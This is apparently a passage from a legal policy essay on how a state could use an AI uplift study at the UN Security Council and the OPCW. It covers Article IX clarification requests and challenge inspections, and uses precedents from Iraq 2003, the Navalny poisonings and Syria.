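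A case from 1959 supports Zanders better. Laos had complained of foreign aggression, and the Council set up a subcommittee of four of its members to make inquiries. The Soviet Union voted against it, but the president ruled that the question was procedural, so the subcommittee went ahead. Lawyers now generally treat a decision to investigate as substantive, partly because an investigation can begin a chain of events that leads to sanctions or force. The permanent members also claim a veto over whether a question is procedural, so A could not count on the precedent.

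Article 27(3) of the Charter might also help, because it requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the Council votes on settling it peacefully. Britain abstained in 1947 when the Council considered the *Corfu Channel* dispute. Since 1960 members have hardly ever followed the rule, and both Russia and the United States voted in 2022. Even if the Council revived the rule, B's allies could still use their vetoes, and the rule does not apply to votes on sanctions.

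### Threats to peace under the UN Charter

Under Article 35 of the Charter, any UN member can bring to the Council a dispute or a situation that might cause international friction. Article 34 lets the Council investigate whether the dispute or situation is likely to endanger peace. A would not have to allege that B had broken a treaty.

Article 39 gives the Council its strongest powers. If the Council determines that there is a "threat to the peace, breach of the peace, or act of aggression", it can impose sanctions that every UN member must apply, or authorise force. It can find a threat even when no one is to blame. In September 2014 it determined that the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, which no government had caused, was a threat to international peace and security.

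The Charter sets no standard of proof or minimum probability for a threat. That makes a forecast easier to use, but A would still have to show that the danger is large, and a risk ratio alone is not enough for that. The Council would also need evidence about how many people are trying to cause harm, how much they could cause, and how well the public version of the model resists misuse.

### Resolution 1540 and weapons in private hands

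The Council has already acted against the risk that private groups will acquire nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, governments feared that terrorists would turn to such weapons. In early 2004 the Pakistani scientist Abdul Qadeer Khan admitted to selling nuclear technology abroad through a secret network. On 28 April that year the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1540, which affirms that the spread of these weapons is a threat to international peace and security. The resolution contains no accusation against a particular state and no estimate of the probability of an attack.

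It requires all states to:

- give no support to non-state actors that try to acquire or use such weapons;
- adopt and enforce "appropriate effective" laws that forbid non-state actors to make, acquire or use them, or to help others do so;
- keep dangerous materials secure, and control the export of those materials and related technology.

Resolution 1540 covers A's concern better than the BWC in one respect, because it requires B to control technology that leaves the country, whereas B's duty to prevent weapons under Article IV stops at the limits of its jurisdiction or control. However, the resolution's controls apply to technology covered by international treaties and arrangements or listed on a national control list. If B has not listed AI models, it can argue that the resolution does not cover its company's chatbot. In 2016 the Council asked states to take account of rapid advances in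 science when they apply the resolution, but it set no rule for AI. The committee that monitors the resolution reviews states' reports and helps states comply, but it does not judge alleged violations.

An uplift estimate could help justify a similar finding about AI. In 2004 the Council knew that terrorists wanted such weapons and that a black market in nuclear technology existed. Uplift studies could add evidence on how much easier AI makes these weapons to build. The Council could then require every state to have advanced models tested for biological and chemical risks before release. Since testing is a small burden compared with the harm from a successful attack, even uncertain results might justify that requirement. Hong and colleagues' estimate of about an 85 percent probability that AI gives novices some help on a typical laboratory task would be a reasonable argument for required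 testing, but a very poor one for sanctions against B.

Several governments, including India's, objected in 2004 that the Security Council's 15 members were making law for the whole world. They could make the same objection to a resolution on AI.

### What the Council has done about AI

The Council has discussed AI several times, mostly in general terms. It held its first formal meeting on the subject in July 2023, according to Security Council Report's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). CADE's *UN Security Council holds high-level debate on artificial intelligence* reports that, at a debate in September 2025, members disagreed about whether to govern AI centrally or leave it to national rules.

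On 23 September 2026 the Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. France, which convened it, argued that the subject belongs before the Council because AI makes biological and chemical expertise easier to get. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, replied that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Center on International Cooperation, *From the General Assembly to the Security Council*, 2026). Russia's representative said that each state should decide its own controls on AI (尚 and 谭, *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, 2026). The meeting was a briefing, and neither source mentions a resolution or a threat finding.

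Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the Council to start with narrow agreements, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports his view that such misuse is serious enough for the Council and should not be left to economic or technology ministries. The ban would add little to existing law, because the BWC already forbids states to develop biological weapons by any method and Resolution 1540 requires them to prohibit non-state actors from doing so.

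Another of Amodei's proposals would matter more to State A. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) describes it as a system of evaluation and verification that would let states assess the capabilities of advanced models. If A and B both took part, B would find it harder to dismiss an unfavourable uplift result.

Agreeing on wording is difficult even for terrorism, which may be an easier subject. On 11 September 2026, members were due to adopt their first presidential statement on terrorism in five years, after reportedly tense talks over how to refer to particular groups and new technology (Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026)).

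### Iraq in 2003

The American case against Iraq shows how badly an argument from capability can go wrong. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes. There were good reasons to distrust Iraq, which had used chemical weapons in the 1980s and hidden its biological weapons programme from inspectors until 1995. In November 2002 the Council unanimously decided in Resolution 1441 that Iraq remained in "material breach" of its obligations, and gave it a final chance to comply. Inspectors returned later that month.

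On 5 February 2003 the US secretary of state, Colin Powell, presented the Council with intercepted conversations, satellite photographs and informers' accounts. He said that Iraq had at least seven mobile factories for making biological agents, and estimated that it had between 100 and 500 tons of chemical agent. In one photograph, he identified a vehicle at a munitions site as a decontamination truck, which he took as a sign of chemical weapons.

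Hans Blix, who led the UN's chemical and biological inspectors, replied nine days later that the reported movement of munitions there "could just as easily have been a routine activity". In other words, the likelihood ratio was about 1. He also discussed 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent that Iraq could not account for, and warned that "one must not jump to the conclusion that they exist". The inspectors had found only a few empty chemical munitions, as well as missiles with a longer range than the Council allowed.

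In March the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, Mohamed ElBaradei, reported no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme. He added that documents describing Iraqi purchases of uranium from Niger were not authentic. Blix said that the remaining work would take months. The United States, the United Kingdom and Spain failed to win the Council's support for an ultimatum, and an American-led coalition invaded on 20 March.

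After the invasion, the American-led Iraq Survey Group searched the country and reported in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991 and had not resumed production. It found no direct evidence of plans for a new biological weapons programme after 1996, although it believed Saddam Hussein wanted to keep the ability to restart weapons programmes once sanctions ended. The story of the mobile factories came mainly from an Iraqi engineer in Germany, code-named Curveball, whom American intelligence officers had not been able to question. He later admitted making it up.

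Suspicion of Iraq was reasonable, but American analysts treated missing records and the ability to make weapons as evidence that the weapons existed. A US presidential commission concluded in 2005 that the intelligence agencies were "dead wrong" in almost all of their pre-war judgments about Iraq's weapons. It also found that analysts may have seen more activity at suspected chemical sites partly because satellites were photographing them more often. Uplift studies could similarly make a country seem more dangerous if its companies test their models often and publish the results than if they do neither.

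A has a much weaker case against B's laboratory than Powell had against Iraq. B has no record of using or hiding such weapons, and A has no photographs or witnesses, even unreliable ones. If A obtained specific evidence, the lesson from Iraq would be to let inspectors test it before anyone acted on it.

### Whether threat findings are too political

Critics object that the Council's threat findings depend more on power than on evidence. If B is a permanent member or a close ally of one, a veto can protect it from any finding. If B has no such ally, it could face sanctions over a model no more dangerous than American or Chinese ones. B would also have no right to a hearing before independent judges, and the Council would not have to meet a fixed standard of proof.

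Defenders reply that the Council is supposed to act before harm occurs, which a court usually cannot do. A state might not be in breach of its treaty duty to prevent weapons until someone under its jurisdiction has made one. A finding of responsibility after a biological attack would come too late for the victims. The Council can also respond to a threat without blaming anyone, as it did with Ebola.

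This reply is convincing for rules that apply to every state, such as those in Resolution 1540, but much less so for penalties against one state, because penalties based on a forecast could seriously harm an innocent government. A resolution requiring all countries to test advanced models would avoid most of this unfairness. But it would need the consent of the United States and China, which have most of the leading AI companies, and the American position as of September 2026 makes that unlikely.

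### What State A's study could achieve

State A could submit its study by either route, since neither Article VI nor the Charter has a rule that would exclude it.

In a complaint under Article VI, the study would be relevant only to the charge that B failed to prevent others from making weapons, and it could not prove that charge. If A added evidence that B's government knew of the result, had an effective safeguard available and did nothing, A might be able to justify an investigation. The Council could still refuse to investigate, however good that evidence was.

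The study is directly relevant under the Charter because the Council can consider what the model might help people do in the future. Together with other studies and evidence that people are trying to make weapons, it could justify a debate or a general requirement to test models. Since the Charter sets no standard of proof, nine members could also vote for sanctions against B based on the study alone, as long as no permanent member vetoed them. The vote would be procedurally lawful, but the sanctions would punish B for a risk that nobody had shown to be unusually large or B's fault.

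## Clarification requests and challenge inspections at the OPCW

No state has a veto at the OPCW, unlike in the UN Security Council, where a single veto can stop a complaint. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can find a state in breach of the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) with 28 votes, a two-thirds majority. Article IX of the treaty also gives a state that suspects another of a breach several ways to get answers, from a written question to an inspection that the accused state has no right to refuse.

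To use these procedures, State A needs a case involving chemical weapons. Suppose its researchers ran a second study, in which novices attempted a harmless chemical synthesis, and those using the model from State B's company again succeeded three times as often as those without it. A makes the same two charges as before, now about chemical weapons: that B does too little to prevent others from making them, and that B's military is using the model to make them.

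### Written questions with a ten-day deadline

Under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state that doubts another state's compliance should, whenever possible, first ask that state directly. The other state must reply within ten days, provide "information sufficient to answer the doubt or concern raised" and explain how this information resolves the matter. Article V of the Biological Weapons Convention sets no such deadline.

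A can attach its study to a clarification request and ask about tests and safeguards, as it could in a consultation under Article V. The study gives A almost nothing to ask about B's military except whether it is making nerve agents, which B could answer in one word. If A also knew that a particular military plant had bought corrosion-resistant reactors, it could ask what the plant makes in them and compare the answer with the plant's other purchases.

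Other members might not treat a lack of rules for AI models as a breach. *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Trapp, 2019) notes that 97 members still had gaps in their national measures in 2013, sixteen years after the treaty entered into force. The OPCW mostly treated such gaps as "implementation deficiencies" and offered help with drafting laws. If it did the same for B, A might get better regulation of the model without any finding against B.

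The main weakness of written questions is that nobody judges whether an answer is sufficient. In August 2020 someone poisoned the Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny with a Novichok nerve agent, and he was flown to Berlin for treatment. Russia was the first to use the ten-day rule. Interfax's *Moscow demands Berlin provide all info on Navalny case within 10 days* reports that Russia asked Germany for test results and samples that September.

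In October 2021, 45 states put their own questions to Russia. Two days later, Russia replied with counter-questions and more than 230 pages of mostly old correspondence, according to the Arms Control Association's *45 OPCW States Demand Answers About Navalny*. France replied that investigating the crime was primarily Russia's responsibility, and Sweden referred questions about the chemical's formula to Germany (Meduza's *Germany, UK, France, and Sweden reply to Russia’s questions about Navalny’s poisoning* (2021)). The Russian Federation (2022) complained that Germany had called the formula classified on the grounds that disclosing it would show what the German military knew about chemical weapons. In spring 2022, the European Union (2022) was still asking Russia for substantive replies.

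Germany's reason for secrecy was plausible, and A might also have to withhold details of its study if they could help a weapons maker.

### Clarification through the Executive Council

If B's answer doesn't satisfy A, A can ask the Executive Council to obtain a better one. The Council must forward the request within 24 hours, and B again has ten days to reply. If A considers the reply inadequate, it can ask for further clarification, and the Council may have the OPCW's Director-General set up a group of experts to examine "all available information and data" and report on the facts. A can then request a special session of the Council, in which both states can take part even if neither has a seat. That rule would matter to Russia, which again failed to win a seat in November 2026, according to Life.ru's *Исполнительный совет ОЗХО вновь сформировали без участия России* (2026).

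The expert group is a better forum for A's study than anything in the Biological Weapons Convention. If OPCW staff lack the right knowledge, the group can include outside experts, who could be specialists in AI. They could check the study's data and ask B's company for its own tests. The OPCW has also begun to study AI, and its *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) describes a temporary working group's report on the subject, which covers topics such as automated laboratories and the prediction of molecules' properties. But on the charge against B's military, even the best experts could report only that the study contains no facts about that military.

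The most prominent recent use of this procedure also concerns Navalny, who returned to Russia in 2021 and died in prison there in February 2024. Two years later, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom announced that samples from his body contained epibatidine, a toxin found in South American frogs. On 5 March 2026 they asked the Council to obtain clarification from Russia. France (2026) read out their four questions: how the toxin was given to Navalny, what Russia had done to identify those responsible, how long it had run a chemical weapons programme based on epibatidine, and why it had not declared that programme.

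The evidence supports the questions about Navalny's death much better than the questions about a programme. Epibatidine does not occur naturally in Russia, and Navalny was in the state's custody. The European Union (2026) said poisoning was "highly likely" to have caused his death, and the Czech Republic (2026) saw no "plausible benign explanation" for the toxin. Russia's representative suggested that someone in the West could have added the toxin to the samples (TASS's *Russia's permanent OPCW rep suggests West falsified Navalny results*). This is possible in principle, since the samples had been abroad for a long time, but Russia would need evidence that it happened.

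Korczynski (2026), in *Statement of Dr. Nikolaus J. Korczynski*, also inferred on Germany's behalf that Russia had developed a second undeclared chemical weapons programme, in addition to Novichok. One murder is weaker evidence of a programme, because it takes very little poison, and chemists have known how to synthesise epibatidine since the 1990s. Meduza's *Europe says it has proof Russia fatally poisoned Alexey Navalny* notes that it was unclear whether the five governments had any evidence of a programme beyond the laboratory analyses. The governments did not need such evidence to allege a breach, since the treaty forbids even a single use.

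Russia argued that the treaty did not cover epibatidine, according to Kyiv Post's *‘Absurd Insinuations’*. The Director-General disagreed, writing that any toxic chemical, whether it comes from a frog or a laboratory, counts as a chemical weapon if someone uses its toxicity to kill or harm people.

The OPCW's *Circulation of the Response by the Russian Federation* (2026) shows that Russia replied on 13 March, within the deadline. The Council kept the matter on its agenda. France wrote to the Council again on 4 May, according to the OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524 (dated 4 May 2026)* (2026). That was exactly 60 days after the original request, which matters under Article IX.

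### A special session of the Conference

If the Council has not resolved a concern within 60 days, the state that raised it can request a special session of the Conference, the OPCW's full membership. It can request one sooner if it considers the matter urgent. One third of the 193 members, or 65, must support the request. The Conference can then recommend any measure it thinks appropriate.

A special session can have large effects. In June 2018, at a session called outside the clarification procedure, members voted 82 to 24 to let the OPCW identify the perpetrators of chemical attacks in Syria. A might find 65 governments willing to discuss common tests for AI models, and could reasonably cite its study when making the case. A would have much more difficulty finding 65 to support a session on B's alleged weapons programme based on a study of novices.

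No case moves to the next step automatically. In 2025 Mauritania, Chad and Benin asked the Council to obtain clarification from Sudan, where chemical weapons had allegedly been used in the civil war, and Sudan replied. In March 2026 the Director-General told the Council that he had received no "sufficiently substantiated request" to do more and that his staff had no authority to act on their own initiative. If A wants more than an exchange of letters, it has to supply the evidence itself.

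### What a request for a challenge inspection must contain

A can request a challenge inspection without going through the earlier steps. Part X of the treaty's Verification Annex, reproduced in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, lists what the request must include:

- the state to inspect and the point where the inspectors will enter it;
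- the size and type of the site;
- the treaty provisions that the state may have broken;
- the nature and circumstances of the suspected breach, with all appropriate information behind the concern;
- the name of A's observer, whom B may refuse to admit.

A must also give the site's location, if possible with coordinates to the nearest second (about 30 metres on the ground), and draw the boundary at least 10 metres outside any building.

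An uplift figure doesn't identify a site or an act, so A cannot complete this form from its study. A could name B's largest chemical plant, but the inspectors would then be searching almost at random. Suppose that after reading the study, the diplomat from the earlier example puts the probability of a weapons programme at 5.9 percent. If a programme is equally likely to be at any of 20 plants, and inspectors at the right plant would detect it 60 percent of the time, finding nothing at one plant would lower the probability only to 5.8 percent.

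The inspection would be far more informative if A had a procurement record like the one in the earlier example, which raised the probability of a programme to 51 percent, and if any programme had to be at the plant that bought the equipment. Finding nothing there would lower the probability to 30 percent, while finding evidence of a programme would raise it to near certainty.

A good uplift study might then help explain why the matter is urgent. Suppose analysts thought the plant's chemists would need a year to turn their purchases into a weapon, but a study showed that AI cuts the time for similar work to four months. That would give A a reason to request an inspection now instead of spending two months on clarification. A's own study tested novices, so it cannot show how much AI speeds up chemists' work, and Anthropic's 2026 comparison of chemists with and without its model involved only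 ten people.

### How the Council can stop an inspection

The Director-General checks that the request contains the required information, and preparations for the inspection begin. The Executive Council then has 12 hours to stop the inspection if it considers the request "frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the scope" of the treaty. Stopping it requires the votes of three quarters of all members, or 31 of 41, and neither the requesting state nor the inspected state can vote.

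The rule strongly favours inspection. If neither A nor B has a seat, 11 members can save the inspection by opposing the motion, abstaining or staying away. If both have seats, nine can. Even the Council's 2020 decision against Syria, which passed with 29 votes, would have fallen two short of the 31 needed to stop an inspection.

If A cited only its study and named a plant it had no reason to suspect, the Council could fairly call the request frivolous. The request could still survive, because 31 governments would have to agree within half a day that it was frivolous. A request that included the procurement record would not be frivolous, even though there would still be almost an even chance that B was innocent.

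### Managed access and the 84-hour limit

The inspectors, none of whom may come from A or B, then work to these limits:

| Stage | Time limit |
|---|---|
| Notice to B, including the location | At least 12 hours before the inspectors arrive in the country |
| B starts recording vehicles that leave the site | Within 12 hours of their arrival |
| B brings the inspectors to the edge of the site | Within 36 hours of their arrival |
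| B lets them inside | Within 108 hours of their arrival |
| Inspection | At most 84 hours, unless B agrees to extend it |
| Preliminary report | Within 72 hours of the team's return |
| Final report | Within 30 days of the end of the inspection |

B could therefore have about five days between learning the location and letting anyone in. That is enough time to move containers, but it may not be enough to remove every trace of a chemical from drains and soil. B would have much less time at plants it has already declared to the OPCW, where the inspectors must reach the edge of the site within 24 hours. The inspectors can take samples around the edge of the site while they wait to enter.

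Inside, B and the inspectors negotiate what the inspectors may see, an arrangement called managed access. B can protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons by removing papers, covering equipment or logging off computers, but it cannot use these rights to hide a breach. If it keeps something covered, it must make every reasonable effort to show in another way that the object is harmless, for example by lifting part of the cover.

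B may also restrict sample analysis to the chemicals on the treaty's three lists, called schedules, and their breakdown products. This could prevent inspectors from detecting an unusual poison. Epibatidine is not listed, although the Director-General describes it as more toxic than the nerve agent VX. A new poison designed with an AI model's help would not be listed either.

### Whether a data centre could be an inspection site

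A challenge inspection can take place at "any facility or location" under B's jurisdiction or control, so a data centre or an AI company's office could qualify in principle. But A would need to explain what breach inspectors should look for there. If A complained only that the model was too helpful, the Council could reasonably find the request beyond the treaty's scope, because having a general-purpose model is not a breach. A would have a better case if it alleged that B's military had used a particular account to plan nerve agent production at a named plant. The company's records might then contain evidence of the purpose.

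Inspectors would still have trouble getting that evidence. B could log off the computers, but would then have to answer the concern another way, perhaps by showing the inspectors the records of that account. The inspectors could not easily tell whether the records were complete, because someone could have deleted files during the five days before access. Inspectors may check vehicles leaving the site, but not people or their private cars, so an employee could carry out a hard drive. Part X also has no procedure for monitoring data that leaves over a network, and the company might store the records in State C.

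The OPCW does have experience with documents. In January 2026 Syria's new authorities gave its staff 34 sealed boxes containing more than 50,000 pages. But those authorities were cooperating, and the staff did not have to finish within 84 hours. For A, the suspected plant would be a better site for a challenge inspection. If B wanted to clear up doubts about the company, the two governments could agree to a visit, which Article IX also allows, and bring people who know how to examine an AI developer's records.

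### Review and penalties

The final report contains the inspectors' factual findings and an assessment of how well B cooperated. The Executive Council reviews it and considers whether B broke the treaty, whether the request was within the treaty's scope, and whether A abused its right to make one. If it finds abuse, the Council can consider making A pay some of the inspection's costs. An honest mistake is not necessarily abuse, but A would find it hard to defend requesting an inspection of a plant it had picked at random, because Article IX requires states to refrain from "unfounded inspection requests".

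If the Council finds a problem, it can ask B to correct it by a deadline. If B misses the deadline, Article XII allows the Conference to restrict or suspend B's rights under the treaty. The article also allows the Conference to recommend collective measures by members, though not force, if a banned activity could seriously damage the treaty's aims. In especially grave cases, it allows the OPCW to take the matter to the UN General Assembly and the Security Council.

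Nobody had used Article XII when Trapp wrote in 2019. In April 2021 the Conference suspended Syria's right to vote and hold office in the OPCW, according to FDD (2025). The suspension needed no challenge inspection because members relied on the OPCW's investigation of the attacks on Ltamenah. It outlasted the Assad government. In July 2026 the Executive Council adopted a proposal by Qatar, with 66 co-sponsors, to restore Syria's rights (Libnanews, *OPCW Executive Council Adopts Draft Decision by Qatar to Reinstate Syria's Rights*, 2026).

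### Why states have not requested challenge inspections

OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) confirms that no state requested a challenge inspection between 1997 and July 2025. OPCW's *Report of the 111th Session of the Executive Council* (March 2026) records the clarification requests about Russia and Sudan but no challenge inspection.

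One reason is that states have easier alternatives. A state that suffers a chemical attack can invite OPCW experts to its own territory, as Britain did after the Novichok poisonings in Salisbury in 2018. Ukraine has had three such visits, which confirmed that battlefield samples contained CS, a riot control agent that the treaty bans as a method of warfare. Russia accuses Ukraine of using toxic chemicals too, and requested a visit in July 2025. It hopes the experts will come in 2027, according to Izvestia's *Следствие везли* (2026).

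These visits do not explain why no state has asked to inspect a suspected weapons laboratory in another country. Trapp points out that Britain alluded to an undeclared Russian programme after the Salisbury poisoning but never formally pursued it as a compliance matter at the OPCW. States may hold back partly to protect their intelligence sources. A request must include the information behind the concern, and the accused state receives the request, so it might be able to work out who had been spying on it.

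Practical obstacles seem less important. By May 2025, 51 members had not told the OPCW where inspectors could enter their territory, and 107 had given it no information about the radio frequencies inspectors could use. These gaps could delay a challenge inspection, but they hardly explain why no member requested one in 28 years.

The Syrian case suggests that the Council's power to block inspections was not the main obstacle either. In 2013 the Council ordered OPCW staff to inspect any site that a member state linked to Syria's chemical weapons programme, unless the Director-General thought it unwarranted or consultations resolved the matter. The Council kept no power to stop these inspections, yet no state requested one. Trapp believes that governments feared the political risks of using the formal procedures, and that a failed investigation could have damaged those procedures. The OPCW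 instead created special missions with Syria's consent. These got inspectors into the country, but they depended on what Syria and later Russia would accept, and their procedures were easier to dispute.

*Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the United States and its allies should have requested a challenge inspection instead of bombing Syrian sites in April 2018. An inspection would have been lawful and far less dangerous. But OPCW inspectors had visited one of the targets, the Barzah research centre, twice in 2017 without seeing anything inconsistent with the treaty. If inspectors had found nothing again, Syria would have presented that as proof of its innocence.

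Since Assad's fall in December 2024, the OPCW has learned that more than 100 locations may have been involved in Syria's chemical weapons programme. This partly supports both positions, because there was a great deal for inspectors to find, but the accusing governments would have needed to know which locations to name.

European governments may now have a site in Russia to propose for a challenge inspection. In July 2026 the EU sanctioned six Russians over the development of epibatidine, and four of them work at a research centre called Signal, according to Radio Azattyk's *ЕС ввёл санкции против создателей яда, которым отравили Навального* (2026). Britain sanctioned two research staff (The Jerusalem Post's *UK sanctions Russians involved with chemical weapons that killed Navalny*). A challenge inspection of the centre could produce evidence that other states would trust more. But Russia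 could use the delay before access to clean up the site, and could then limit sample analysis to scheduled chemicals. Sanctions avoid both problems but leave outsiders with less evidence to check.

### The standing of A's study at the OPCW

A could submit its study at every step. Article IX does not exclude any type of information, and Part X lets a state add to an inspection request any information it considers necessary.

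Relevance is harder to establish. Trapp argues that technical methods can help settle a compliance question only if their findings relate directly to it, others can reproduce them within a known margin of error, and states have accepted criteria for judging them. A chemical analysis of samples from B's plant could meet all three conditions. Other laboratories might reproduce A's uplift result, but it does not relate directly to what the plant makes, and states have not agreed how much uplift is too much. As under the Biological Weapons Convention, the study is more relevant to the charge about prevention.

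B would probably also dismiss the study as probabilistic. Syria and Russia made that objection to some of the OPCW's findings on the 2018 chlorine attack in Douma, but it was weak because the investigators had cylinders, samples and witnesses from a known place. B would have a good objection if A accused it of making nerve agent at its plant and had only the study as evidence.

The study could be enough to oblige B to answer questions about its safeguards within ten days, and perhaps to persuade the Council to appoint experts. The study alone could not justify a challenge inspection, but A could use the procurement record to request one without the study.
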